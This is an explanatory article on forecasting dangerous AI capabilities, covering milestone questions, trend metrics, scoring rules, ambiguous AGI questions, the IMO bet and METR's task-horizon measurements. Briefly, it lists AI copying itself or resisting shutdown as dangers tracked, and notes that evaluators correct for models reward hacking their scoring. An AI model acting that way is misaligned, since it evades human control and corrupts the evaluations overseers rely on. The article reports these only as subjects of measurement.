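# Milestone questions and trend metrics in forecasting progress toward dangerous AI

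## What are milestone questions and trend metrics?

AI forecasters estimate what AI systems will be able to do and when. Some of their work concerns abilities that could cause large-scale harm. Forecasters cannot observe those abilities before they exist, so they use evidence that is easier to check. Some ask about specific events (milestone questions), while others track a number over time (a trend metric) and extend the curve.

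A milestone question asks whether or when a stated event will happen. An example is "Will an AI win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025?" The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for secondary-school students in which roughly the top twelfth win gold. A forecaster answers with a probability, such as 30%. At the deadline, someone uses the resolution criteria, the written rules for settling the question, to decide whether the answer is yes or no.

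A trend metric is a quantity that researchers measure repeatedly and can extrapolate. One example is the 50% time horizon, which the nonprofit evaluator METR defines in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by the time human experts need for a task. If a model has a 50% time horizon of five hours, METR expects it to succeed about half the time on software tasks that take an expert five hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A forecaster answers a question such as "What will the best 50% time horizon be at the end of 2026?" with a range of values and a probability for each part of the range.

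### What counts as dangerous

People who track dangerous AI usually focus on three abilities. The first is substantial help with a biological or cyber attack. The concern is uplift, meaning how much faster or better people work with AI than without it. A model that talks a novice through steps that used to need a specialist provides a lot of uplift, unlike one that just repeats a textbook. The second ability is autonomous action outside human control, such as copying itself to other computers or resisting being shut down. The third is automating AI research.

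Automated research is on the list because it could make every other ability arrive sooner, though it does no damage directly. If AI systems did most of the work of building their successors, each generation might arrive faster than the one before. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review that language models largely drafted and researchers checked, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call the degree to which AI speeds up AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains. They caution that research may be getting harder, in which case more automation would only keep progress at its present pace.

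None of these abilities requires artificial general intelligence (AGI), the loosely defined point at which machines match people across most kinds of work. Sarma and colleagues note that this is why OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written safety policies around specific capabilities. These policies set danger thresholds, which are levels of capability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards or take other action. Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for autonomous AI research.

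Forecasts about the same capability can also refer to different dates. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is widely deployed and when it visibly affects society. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. For dangerous capabilities, the earliest date matters most, because a model can do harm, or someone can steal it, before it goes on sale.

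### Who forecasts, and for whom

Developers need warning because safeguards take time to build, and governments need it for much the same reason. Sarma and colleagues advise US agencies to write down in advance which developments would change their plans. Their examples are AI systems that complete multiweek software projects unaided and the automation of more than half of AI research. Either would require planners to reconsider the assumption that advanced AI is a long way off.

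Evaluators supply much of the evidence. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, assessed publicly available models on abilities that bear on AI research. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR used inside access to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Forecasters outside the companies therefore lack some of the best data.

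The forecasts come from public websites and surveys. Anyone can put a probability on a question on Metaculus or Manifold, which runs as a play-money market. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. AI Digest, which publishes AI explainers, runs a yearly survey. About half of it covers benchmarks related to AI research and the other half covers real-world impact, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

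How much anyone uses the results is less clear. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* includes the complaint that AI questions are seldom tied to a decision. The first question in one Metaculus tournament was how many papers on language processing would appear online by 2030. A question about whether a particular safety research program will succeed would be more useful to a funder, though harder to write and settle.

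### Turning one form into the other

A threshold on a metric is a milestone. Sarma and colleagues give the example of whether an AI system will score above 90% on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, by 2025. Olympiad gold is also a threshold, because contestants earn up to seven points on each of six problems and need a minimum total for the medal. Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* lists a time horizon above 20 hours alongside Anthropic going public, and traders bet on both in the same way.

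The conversion also runs backwards, because a series of graded milestones approximates a metric. Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* put the example question to traders as a ladder of yes/no thresholds. These were some of the prices at the start of February 2026:

| Best 50% time horizon in 2026 will exceed | Traders' probability | Implied chance of ending between this rung and the next |
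|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 92% | 27% |
| 16 hours | 65% | 12% |
| 20 hours | 53% | 8% |
| 21 hours | 45% | 18% |
| 30 hours | 27% | 13% |
| 40 hours | 14% | 9% |
| 50 hours | 5% | 5% (anything higher) |

Subtracting each price from the one above it gives the last column, which is a forecast of the metric itself. The median, the value with even odds on either side, is between 20 and 21 hours. METR builds the time horizon in a similar way, from many yes/no results that each record whether an agent finished a task.

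If a metric grows exponentially, its trend can also be converted into a date for reaching a threshold. The wait equals the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings left, or *d* × log₂(*T*/*H*), where *d* is the doubling time, *T* the threshold and *H* the present value. In January 2026 the best measured time horizon was about five hours, so a 40-hour horizon was three doublings away. That would take 21 months with a doubling time of seven months, or 12 months with a doubling time of four. The prices in Manifold's market *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* together imply a 53% chance that the doubling time will be below four months.

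The two forms convert easily into each other, so the choice between them matters less than it seems to. Forecasters' real disagreements are about what to measure, how to resolve the result and how to extrapolate. The seven-month and four-month answers above come from the same metric and threshold.

Questions about metrics, like questions about events, can turn out to be impossible to settle. One Manifold trader informally polled about a dozen METR staff on the horizon question. On average, they gave a 68% chance of a horizon longer than 16 hours, which was close to the market's odds. But they gave only about a 60% chance that the question would get a clear answer, since METR might no longer be reporting a comparable number by December.

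The most fundamental disagreement is over what to measure. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared two sets of time horizons at 80% success. One set estimated METR's metric from a capability index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. The other came from OpenAI's and Google's data on how AI performs in their own daily work. The benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Converting between question formats can't close a gap like that, so someone has to decide which of the two quantities is the better indicator of danger.

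### How forecasts are scored

The usual measure of accuracy for yes/no forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave an AI a 30% chance of winning Olympiad gold scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if one wins it and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 if none does. Answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25, so a forecaster who averages above 0.25 would have done better by answering 50% each time.

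Because the error is squared, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is 30% but considers reporting 10% to look decisive. Given that belief, the expected score is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21 for reporting 30% and 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.25 for reporting 10%, where lower is better.

The method works less well for rare events, and many of the dangers in question would be rare. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance each year, which takes 50 years on average to arrive. Until then, a forecaster who says 0% every year has the better record. Even over 50 years that include one catastrophe, the forecaster who said 2% has only a slightly better average Brier score, 0.0196 against 0.0200, although the other was badly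 wrong to say the catastrophe could not happen.

Numeric forecasts need a different check, based on where the outcome fell in the forecaster's distribution. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gave a distribution for the best 50% time horizon at the end of 2026, with a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. A final figure of 60 hours would fall in the top fifth. One such result is weak evidence of a bad forecast, because a well-calibrated forecaster should see one about every fifth time. If outcomes land there much more often than that, the forecaster is too conservative. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reported in November that leading models had reached about a human work week on METR's updated tasks. That is close to Cotra's 80th percentile, but the comparison is loose because the tasks changed.

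Judging a forecast only by where the outcome falls in its range can make a very wide range look good. Statisticians therefore also use the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold, as if the Manifold ladder had infinitely many questions. The score therefore penalizes vagueness as well as error.

### The case for each

The main argument for milestone questions is that they are about the events people care about. A health ministry wants to know whether AI will let an amateur make a pathogen, and inferring that from a score on a biology test requires further assumptions about laboratory skill, materials and luck. A question about a well-chosen event covers all of these. It also allows for sudden jumps that no curve would predict. The drawback is slow feedback, since forecasters learn nothing certain from a question about 2035 until that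 year. Some answers come too late to be useful, and *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* gives the example of whether an AI system will cause a catastrophe that kills more than 5% of humanity. Milestones are also hard to define precisely. One forecaster quoted in the paper knew of at least five working definitions of "human-level AGI".

Metrics give early and repeated feedback. Cotra published the 24-hour median forecast on January 14, 2026. In February METR estimated the horizon of a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, and by March 5 Cotra had called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. In those seven weeks, a forecast about the automation of AI research could not have been checked against any result. However, extrapolating a curve assumes that the future will resemble the past,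 and developers who train toward a benchmark can raise the score faster than the ability it is meant to measure. The measurements can also be much less precise than they look on a smooth chart. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is more than three and a half doublings, or about two years of progress at the seven-month rate.

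## Why do milestone questions resolve ambiguously?

People who write a milestone question have to guess which tests will still exist and still be meaningful when the question resolves. Some questions stay open for decades, so the guesses are more likely to be wrong. One of the best-known AI questions on Metaculus has been open since January 2020 and has run into several problems at once.

### The "weakly general AI" question

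Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, gave the question a closing date of 2200. It resolves when a single system can do four things that a typical college-educated person could do easily:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a yearly contest in which judges chatted with programs and people and tried to tell them apart;
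- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences that take common sense to interpret (in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the reader has to work out what "it" is);
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college admissions test, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
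- learn the 1984 Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be "unified", which excludes four specialist programs joined behind one interface. It should, for example, be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or name the objects on the screen while it plays a video game.

By February 2026 the list looked nearly complete. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reported a tally by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI. Mollick credited GPT-3 (2020) with the Winograd schemas, GPT-4 (2023) with the SAT and GPT-4.5 (2025) with the Turing test, leaving only the Atari game.

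That count is generous because it combines three models where the question requires one, although newer models could probably repeat the older results. The limit on SAT exams in the training data is a bigger obstacle. On Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a trader argued that all current language models have SAT questions in their training data, and that no developer will remove them just to satisfy Metaculus. GPT-4 may therefore have reached the required score without meeting the criterion. Traders there also disagreed about which criteria were still unmet. One considered everything done except the Turing test and unification, and another replied that no AI had solved Montezuma's Revenge to the required degree.

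The Turing test has a different problem, because the Loebner contest last ran in 2019 and no program can now win its silver medal. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* resolved as "Ambiguous". The weakly general AI question avoided this outcome because its wording allows any test of the type that would have won the medal, but someone now has to decide whether the test that GPT-4.5 passed is close enough to the Loebner contest. The contest was not a very good standard even when it ran, since programs could improve their chances by imitating human typing errors.

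In 2026 Metaculus still listed the question as open. The median forecast was September 3, 2027, and the middle half of the distribution ran from September 2026 to November 2029. If Mollick's list is right, the forecast is mostly about when someone will get a general-purpose model to learn an old video game under the stated conditions and publish the result. An AI company gains little by doing so. The forecast could be accurate about the date of that result and still be a poor guide to when AI becomes generally capable.

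### Attempts at a better definition

Metaculus also has an AGI question with harder tests. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces an earlier version of its text. A single unified system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges can send text, images and audio and try hard to expose it as a machine. It must also assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions. On MMLU, the 57-subject knowledge test, it must score at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average. On APPS, a set of programming problems, it must solve 90% of the interview-level problems with its first answer.

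This question can resolve even if nobody runs the tests or builds the Ferrari. A demonstration settles it, but so does a "confident credible statement" by the developers that their system could meet the criteria, or a majority vote by a committee of three, made up of the question's author and two AI experts whom the author chooses. This means that a company with a product to sell can settle the question, as can any two members of the committee.

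The criteria have also changed. By February 2026, when Longterm Wiki's *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised* stored a copy, the minimum of 75% in every subject had been removed and only the 90% average remained. A system that scores 40% in one subject and 91% in each of the other 56 averages just over 90%, so it would now pass despite failing under the old criteria. Forecasts made before the change were therefore for a slightly harder question. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* was still open in November 2026, with an estimate of April 2030.

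Matthew Barnett, who has written several AI questions for Metaculus, called an earlier definition of AGI out of date and replaced it with a single demanding Turing test that lasts at least two hours without a break. The judges and human participants must all be experts on current AI and the ways it fails, and all must try to expose the machine. The AI passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the human participants. With ten judges and five human participants, for example, at least five judges would have to rank the AI above at least one person.

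Manifold's *AGI When?*, the market behind the site's AGI countdown, refers traders to Barnett's criteria. These avoid relying on a particular contest, which might close, or a benchmark, which developers can train toward. However, someone has to recruit a group of experts, run the test properly and publish a credible account, and Metaculus administrators then have to judge whether the test was well designed. An AI could be capable of passing the test years before anyone organizes it.

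### The Olympiad bet

The question about gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad was much easier to resolve. It grew out of a November 2021 argument between two AI safety researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, about how AI progress would unfold. They wanted something concrete to bet on, and *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) sets out the terms. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold at one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025, under the contestants' time limits. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

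The stake was "epistemic credit", or how much weight others should give each man's opinion. Yudkowsky had put twice as much probability on gold, so a gold medal would earn him log₂(16/8) = 1 bit. An observer who had trusted the two equally should then give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. If no AI won gold, Christiano would earn log₂(92/84), about an eighth of a bit. Christiano conceded that neither of them had studied the question carefully and that it would be reasonable to update less.

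The terms at first left the deadline unclear. Christiano meant an AI that existed before the contest, while Yudkowsky had spoken of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025. Christiano would have given about 10% for a version that allowed attempts on the 2025 problems until the end of that year. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* was set to resolve YES if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded, so it did not require choosing between the two readings. One trader complained that this rule favored YES, since one man's word was enough. The market's editors noted that the qualifying years were 2023 to 2025, and in July 2024 they changed "by 2025" in the title to "by the end of 2025".

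Early in 2025, traders on Manifold argued about whether OpenAI's o3-mini could resolve the question by solving the 2024 Olympiad problems. One thought it could, provided the model had not seen them in training. Another pointed out that the AI had to exist before the contest. Christiano then said that only the 2025 Olympiad would count from that point on.

Before that contest, Christiano also posted a long note on Manifold about how to judge the result. An AI could write its proofs in ordinary or formal language, but it had to submit a single proof for each problem and would get no partial credit. It had four and a half hours for each day's problems. Its developers had to fix the software, hardware and settings in advance, and they could not make a hundred attempts and report the best. Christiano would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. If real doubt remained, the bet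 would resolve to Christiano's own probability that the proofs deserved gold.

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 out of 42 points, exactly the threshold for gold. OpenAI announced its result first. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025) reproduces the announcement, which described two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet, and said that three former medalists had graded the proofs independently and agreed on the scores. It also reports that the Manifold market had stood at about 40% beforehand. Google announced its result the following Monday, and *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) quotes the Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirming Google's score.

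The mathematician Terence Tao declined to comment on self-reported results whose methods the companies had not disclosed in advance. He listed ways to make the contest easier, such as allowing more time, rewriting the problems, submitting only the best of several attempts or quietly withdrawing after a failure. Christiano's note had rules for most of these, though outsiders had to take OpenAI's word that it had followed them. Google's results were officially graded, so the answer did not depend on whether people trusted OpenAI's graders.

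One commenter on Christiano's post thought OpenAI's result did not yet meet the bet's standards but came close to a win for Yudkowsky. Another thought it did meet Yudkowsky's own wording. The market had jumped to 93%. Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky formally conceded in that thread, but a separate Manifold market covering several subjects, *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad*, resolved YES for mathematics.

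The bet was easier to settle than the AGI questions mainly because other people provided the test and ran it. The Olympiad's organizers wrote new problems, held the contest on a fixed date and had an established way of marking it. AI companies wanted the medal, so forecasters didn't have to ask them to run the test. Christiano had also published a detailed interpretation of the bet before the results came in, which left less room to argue about the wording.

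The IMO question resolved clearly, but the result was not very informative. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) used difficulty ratings by the US team's coach, Evan Chen. The five problems that the AIs solved were rated between 5 and 25, and the one they failed was rated 50. In 2024, a specialized Google system had already solved a problem rated 40. Epoch AI concluded that the medals showed no clearly new ability but did show better reliability, because the systems got five proofs right with a single submission each.

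Christiano had anticipated this problem. In some years a contestant can win gold without solving the hardest problems, so he had also given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the single hardest problem, with a rule for identifying it. He considered this question closer to the real disagreement. In 2025 the gold question resolved in Yudkowsky's favor, but neither company's system solved problem 6, the hardest under Christiano's rule.

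### Questions that people settle by judgment

Some of the things forecasters most want to know aren't measured by any contest or benchmark. In those cases, forecasters can predict what a group of informed people will conclude, an approach known as intersubjective resolution. The Forecasting Research Institute used it in a survey of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP).

The survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. In the slow scenario, it can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. Reality will probably match parts of several scenarios, so the institute asked respondents to predict what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each one as the best match at the end of 2030.

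The institute first reported the answers as ordinary probabilities, with the average expert giving rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”*, pointed out that the respondents had predicted shares of a vote. These can differ, since a candidate expected to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning the election.

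Suppose two people both answer 23%. One is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" whatever happens. The other sees a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that no one will. These two people have very different views about AI, and 23% is also a probability of rapid progress only if the person expects the panel to be unanimous and correct.

For most people the answer would mix beliefs about AI with beliefs about the panel. A forecaster might give rapid progress a 20% chance, expect 80% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens, and expect 15% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected vote share is then 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 15% = 28%, well above the forecaster's 20%. The institute scored answers by squared error, so the best answer would be 28%, whereas under absolute error it would be 15%. Few people will work this out during a long survey, and at least one superforecaster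 who took part later admitted misreading the question.

The institute corrected its wording within weeks. By December 2, 2025, its report stated that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. One author had also agreed to add the words "best matching", because a scenario can be the closest of three without coming true. That author still defended asking about the panel's verdict, on the grounds that it lets the institute reward accurate forecasts. This would be hard if the institute asked for the chance of "rapid progress" and people in 2030 disagreed about whether it had happened. The author added that most LEAP questions are ordinary forecasting questions.

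That is a reasonable defense of asking the question, but correcting the report could not recover the probabilities respondents would have given. The correction also left open how the panel will interpret the scenarios. Bouchard considered the slow scenario close to AGI, while the report's author mentioned respondents who thought AI had already reached it in 2025. If experts disagree that much about the present, their vote in 2030 will partly reflect how they read the descriptions.

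Relying on a single judge can be riskier. The creator of Manifold's market on weak AGI promised to resolve it YES if both the creator and most "industry experts" agreed that it had been achieved. When asked what would happen if nobody had tried the Loebner-type test, the creator said they would use common sense. The creator also told traders that the technology would probably deserve the name "weak AGI" by the deadline, but was betting on NO because the experts might not recognize it. Traders therefore had to predict the opinion of someone who had bet play money on the outcome. The creator of another Manifold market, *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, deleted their account, and traders had to discuss which criteria the market should follow.

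### Five causes, and what strict wording can fix

These cases suggest five main causes of ambiguity. The cases aren't a random sample, so they can't show how often questions resolve ambiguously. Several causes can affect the same question, as with the one about weakly general AI.

A milestone question can also resolve ambiguously because its criteria can be met without the development it was meant to track. For example, a Metaculus question about AI that designs other AI was motivated by the worry that AI might start to improve itself. Its criteria require a system that can, on request, build a programming system able to write speech-recognition software from scratch. Commenters have argued that AI can already meet these criteria, since a coding model can write a short script that trains a standard network on public recordings. But the result would be a mediocre copy of existing technology,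 and the AI would not have improved itself.

| Cause | Example | Would stricter wording have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Obsolete test | The Loebner silver medal | No. The wording was clear, but the contest ended |
| Proxy that misses the intended meaning | AI that writes speech-recognition software | Yes, if the criteria had required a better design than existing ones |
| Missing evidence because nobody ran the test | Whether a model with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data could reach the required score | No. A strict condition is what makes the test unattractive to run |
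| Criteria changed by the body that owns them | The dropped minimum per subject in the stronger AGI question | Only if the question had fixed its original terms |
| Reliance on a judge | The weak AGI market whose creator was also a trader | Mostly, because there would have been less to judge |

Someone other than the forecasting site may control a question's criteria. For instance, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risk categories in its safety policy while forecasters had a question open about it.

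Many forecasters respond to vague questions by writing stricter ones, which reduces the vagueness. Christiano's note settled the arguments about formal proofs and repeated attempts before anyone had a result to defend, and a trader who read it had a much clearer idea of the bet. Without such rules, each side can interpret an unclear result in its own favor.

Strict questions can also resolve ambiguously, because someone has to test every added condition. If a question has four conditions, and each has an independent 90% chance of getting a clear test, the chance that all four do is about 66%. Adding detail also can't show whether the writer chose the right thing to measure. Bouchard cites a survey by AI Impacts, a research group, in which the median date for AGI moved by 69 years when the question mentioned "occupations" instead of "tasks". Both words are clear enough, but people still dispute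 whether they describe the same milestone.

A strict question can therefore resolve without any argument and still give a misleading answer. A few traders on Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* put a 76% chance on the stronger AGI question being settled by a system that doesn't seem like AGI to the market's creator. The market is too small for this forecast to carry much weight.

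Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) resolved NO on July 29, 2025. Two companies had already announced gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but their systems had not been available to the public before the contest. The resolution was correct, and useful to anyone who wanted to know what the public could do with AI that summer. But it was misleading as evidence of what AI could do at all, which matters more for dangerous capabilities.

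In 2021, Yudkowsky had objected to a similar condition in the Olympiad proposal on which the bet drew. It required developers to release the AI as open source before the contest, which he called a "foolish little real-world obstacle". In *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, azsantosk (2023) borrowed the terms of a Metaculus question, dropped the open-source condition and named an adjudicator in case the two sides disagreed. The bet could then pay out on a secret system, but the adjudicator's opinion would have settled any dispute about what that system had done.

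## How is the task-horizon trend measured?

A trend metric only works if someone keeps repeating a comparable test on new AI systems. METR does this for the time horizon, so forecasters don't have to wait for an AI company to enter a contest or test its system on an old video game. But the published figure depends on METR's choices about which tasks to use, how to time people on them and which curve to fit. Reasonable alternatives can halve the figure for the best models.

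The idea of rating AI against people with limited time is older than METR's chart. In 2023 the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed calling a system a "one-minute AGI" or a "one-month AGI" if it could beat most human experts at most intellectual tasks when the experts had that long to work. METR's version is narrower and easier to measure. It mainly covers software, and the AI only has to complete a task, not do it better than a person.

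Human time is a useful measure of difficulty only if longer tasks are harder for AI too, which they usually are in software. According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the time a human expert needs strongly predicts whether a model will succeed. AI agents seem to fail more because they struggle to string together long sequences of actions than because they lack the skill for any single step.

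### Tasks, people and runs

The suite that METR used for most of 2026 had 228 tasks, which take people from a second to more than 20 hours. Of these, 66 were very short software tasks, 157 came from a varied collection called HCAST, and five came from RE-Bench, a set of long problems in machine-learning research. Each task is self-contained, with clear instructions and a program that checks whether the result passes.

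To measure how long a task takes, METR hires specialists in software, machine learning or security with about five years of experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI and try to finish as fast as they can. A programmer's account of the original study, *review measuring ai ability to complete long software tasks*, adds that METR paid people extra for speed or success and set an eight-hour limit.

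METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. If one person finishes in an hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long. Often nobody tried the task or everyone who tried failed, so a researcher has to estimate the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of tasks have no usable measured time. That share is much higher among long tasks.

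To test a new model, METR first tries it on a small separate set of tasks to choose a scaffold, the software that lets the model use tools and work through many steps. It then runs the model six times on each task in the main suite. Staff look for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring without doing the work, and correct the scores where they find it. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks. METR doesn't test every model, so a model's absence from the chart isn't evidence of how capable it is.

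### From success rates to a horizon

At this point METR has a success rate for each task and a human time to set beside it. It fits a curve to these results, separately for each model. METR gives the formula in a March 2026 note on its modeling assumptions:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here *p* is the model's predicted chance of success and *t* is the human time for the task. METR chooses the values of *h* and *β*, which describe the model, that make the observed passes and failures most likely. When *t* equals *h*, the expression in brackets is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope *β* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

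Under this formula, the odds of success are (*h*/*t*)^*β*, so each doubling of the task's length cuts them by the same proportion. For a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6, each doubling cuts the odds by about a third, so the model has a 40% chance of success on a 24-hour task and an 82% chance on a one-hour task.

At the 80% horizon, the odds of success are four to one. Solving for *t* gives *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*), which in the example is 12 hours × 0.099, or about 1 hour 11 minutes. These numbers are close to METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6, the model that led the chart in March 2026. A model that can do 12-hour tasks half the time may therefore fail one in five tasks that take a person little more than an hour. With the same 50% horizon but a slope of 1, the 80% horizon would be three hours, so two models with the same 50% horizon can differ a lot in reliability.

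People who want to rely on an AI might prefer a 99% horizon, which in the example would be only about 20 seconds. METR doesn't report one because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

METR groups the 228 tasks into about 80 families of one to 20 similar tasks. A model that can do one task in a family can often do the rest, so the fit weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. This gives a family of 16 tasks as much influence as four unrelated tasks.

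### What a horizon does not mean

*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that MIT Technology Review has described the chart as often misinterpreted. The most common mistake is to read a 12-hour horizon as the length of time an AI can work on its own, when it measures how long the task would take a person. METR finds that when agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people, partly because they write code in one go and look up fewer things. An agent might also run unattended for 12 hours on a task a person could do in two.

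The total amount of work also doesn't determine a task's length. Solving a thousand separate one-hour math problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. A multi-hour task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a problem that only someone who has followed the earlier fixes can understand.

The 50% is also an average across tasks of that length, not the model's chance of success on each one. METR looked at GPT-5, which then had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern throughout METR's data. In 83% of the pairings of a model with a task, the attempts all passed or all failed, compared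 with about 60% expected if attempts were independent. Something other than length must be making some tasks much harder for a given model, and the horizon doesn't show what it is.

Finally, a horizon doesn't measure the share of jobs an AI can do, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that an AI can replace anyone who works an eight-hour day. METR compares its models with people who have little prior context for a task, like a new hire or a freelancer. An employee who already knows the code would often need much less time. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can score, and METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks.

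METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, though the horizons differed greatly in length, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. The concept hardly applies in some domains. Nguyen and Fithian note that when METR tried it on video understanding, how long a task took humans had little to do with whether an AI succeeded.

### From horizons to a doubling time

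METR plots each model's horizon against its release date, using a logarithmic vertical axis so that exponential growth appears as a straight line. It then fits a line through the models that set a record when they came out, and the slope gives the doubling time.

Two models are enough for a rough estimate of the doubling time. On METR's January 2026 figures, the task horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. That is about six and a half doublings in 32 months, or one every five months. METR's trend line for the period since 2023 gives a doubling time of 131 days, a little over four months, because it also takes account of the models in between.

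The first version of the chart, from March 2025, used 170 tasks and went back to GPT-2 in 2019, which had a horizon of two seconds. It showed a doubling time of about seven months. For Time Horizon 1.1, released in January 2026, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because the instructions were confusing or the task was easy to cheat on. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

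The new tasks changed the trend as well as the individual scores. METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Lowering the early points and raising the late ones makes the line steeper, as a comparison of the doubling times shows:

| Models included | 2025 tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
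| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row is a weak test of how the new tasks affect the trend, because METR kept its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The doubling time depends more on the period measured than on the set of tasks. With a doubling time of 196 days, the time horizon grows about 3.6-fold a year, while with 89 days it grows about 17-fold. METR also noted that it had no strict rule for choosing the new tasks, which probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty. Some of the change between the columns may therefore reflect the tasks rather than the AI.

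Kinniment and colleagues published the third version on November 20, 2026. It adds tasks that take people far longer than those in the original suite. METR needed these because it had considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable since May. The new version also adds open-ended tasks that call for judgment, and models did worse on them. Faisal, citing The Information, named OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra among the models that had reached a time horizon of about a work week and put the doubling time at 3.6 months.

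That is about 110 days, or tenfold growth in a year. The original seven-month doubling time covered models from 2019 onward, and on the 2025 tasks the record since 2024 already gave 109 days, so the difference does not show that progress has become twice as fast since March 2025. In press coverage, Newsroom America and Faisal both describe the original chart as showing a doubling every four months, although that is closer to the later estimates for recent models.

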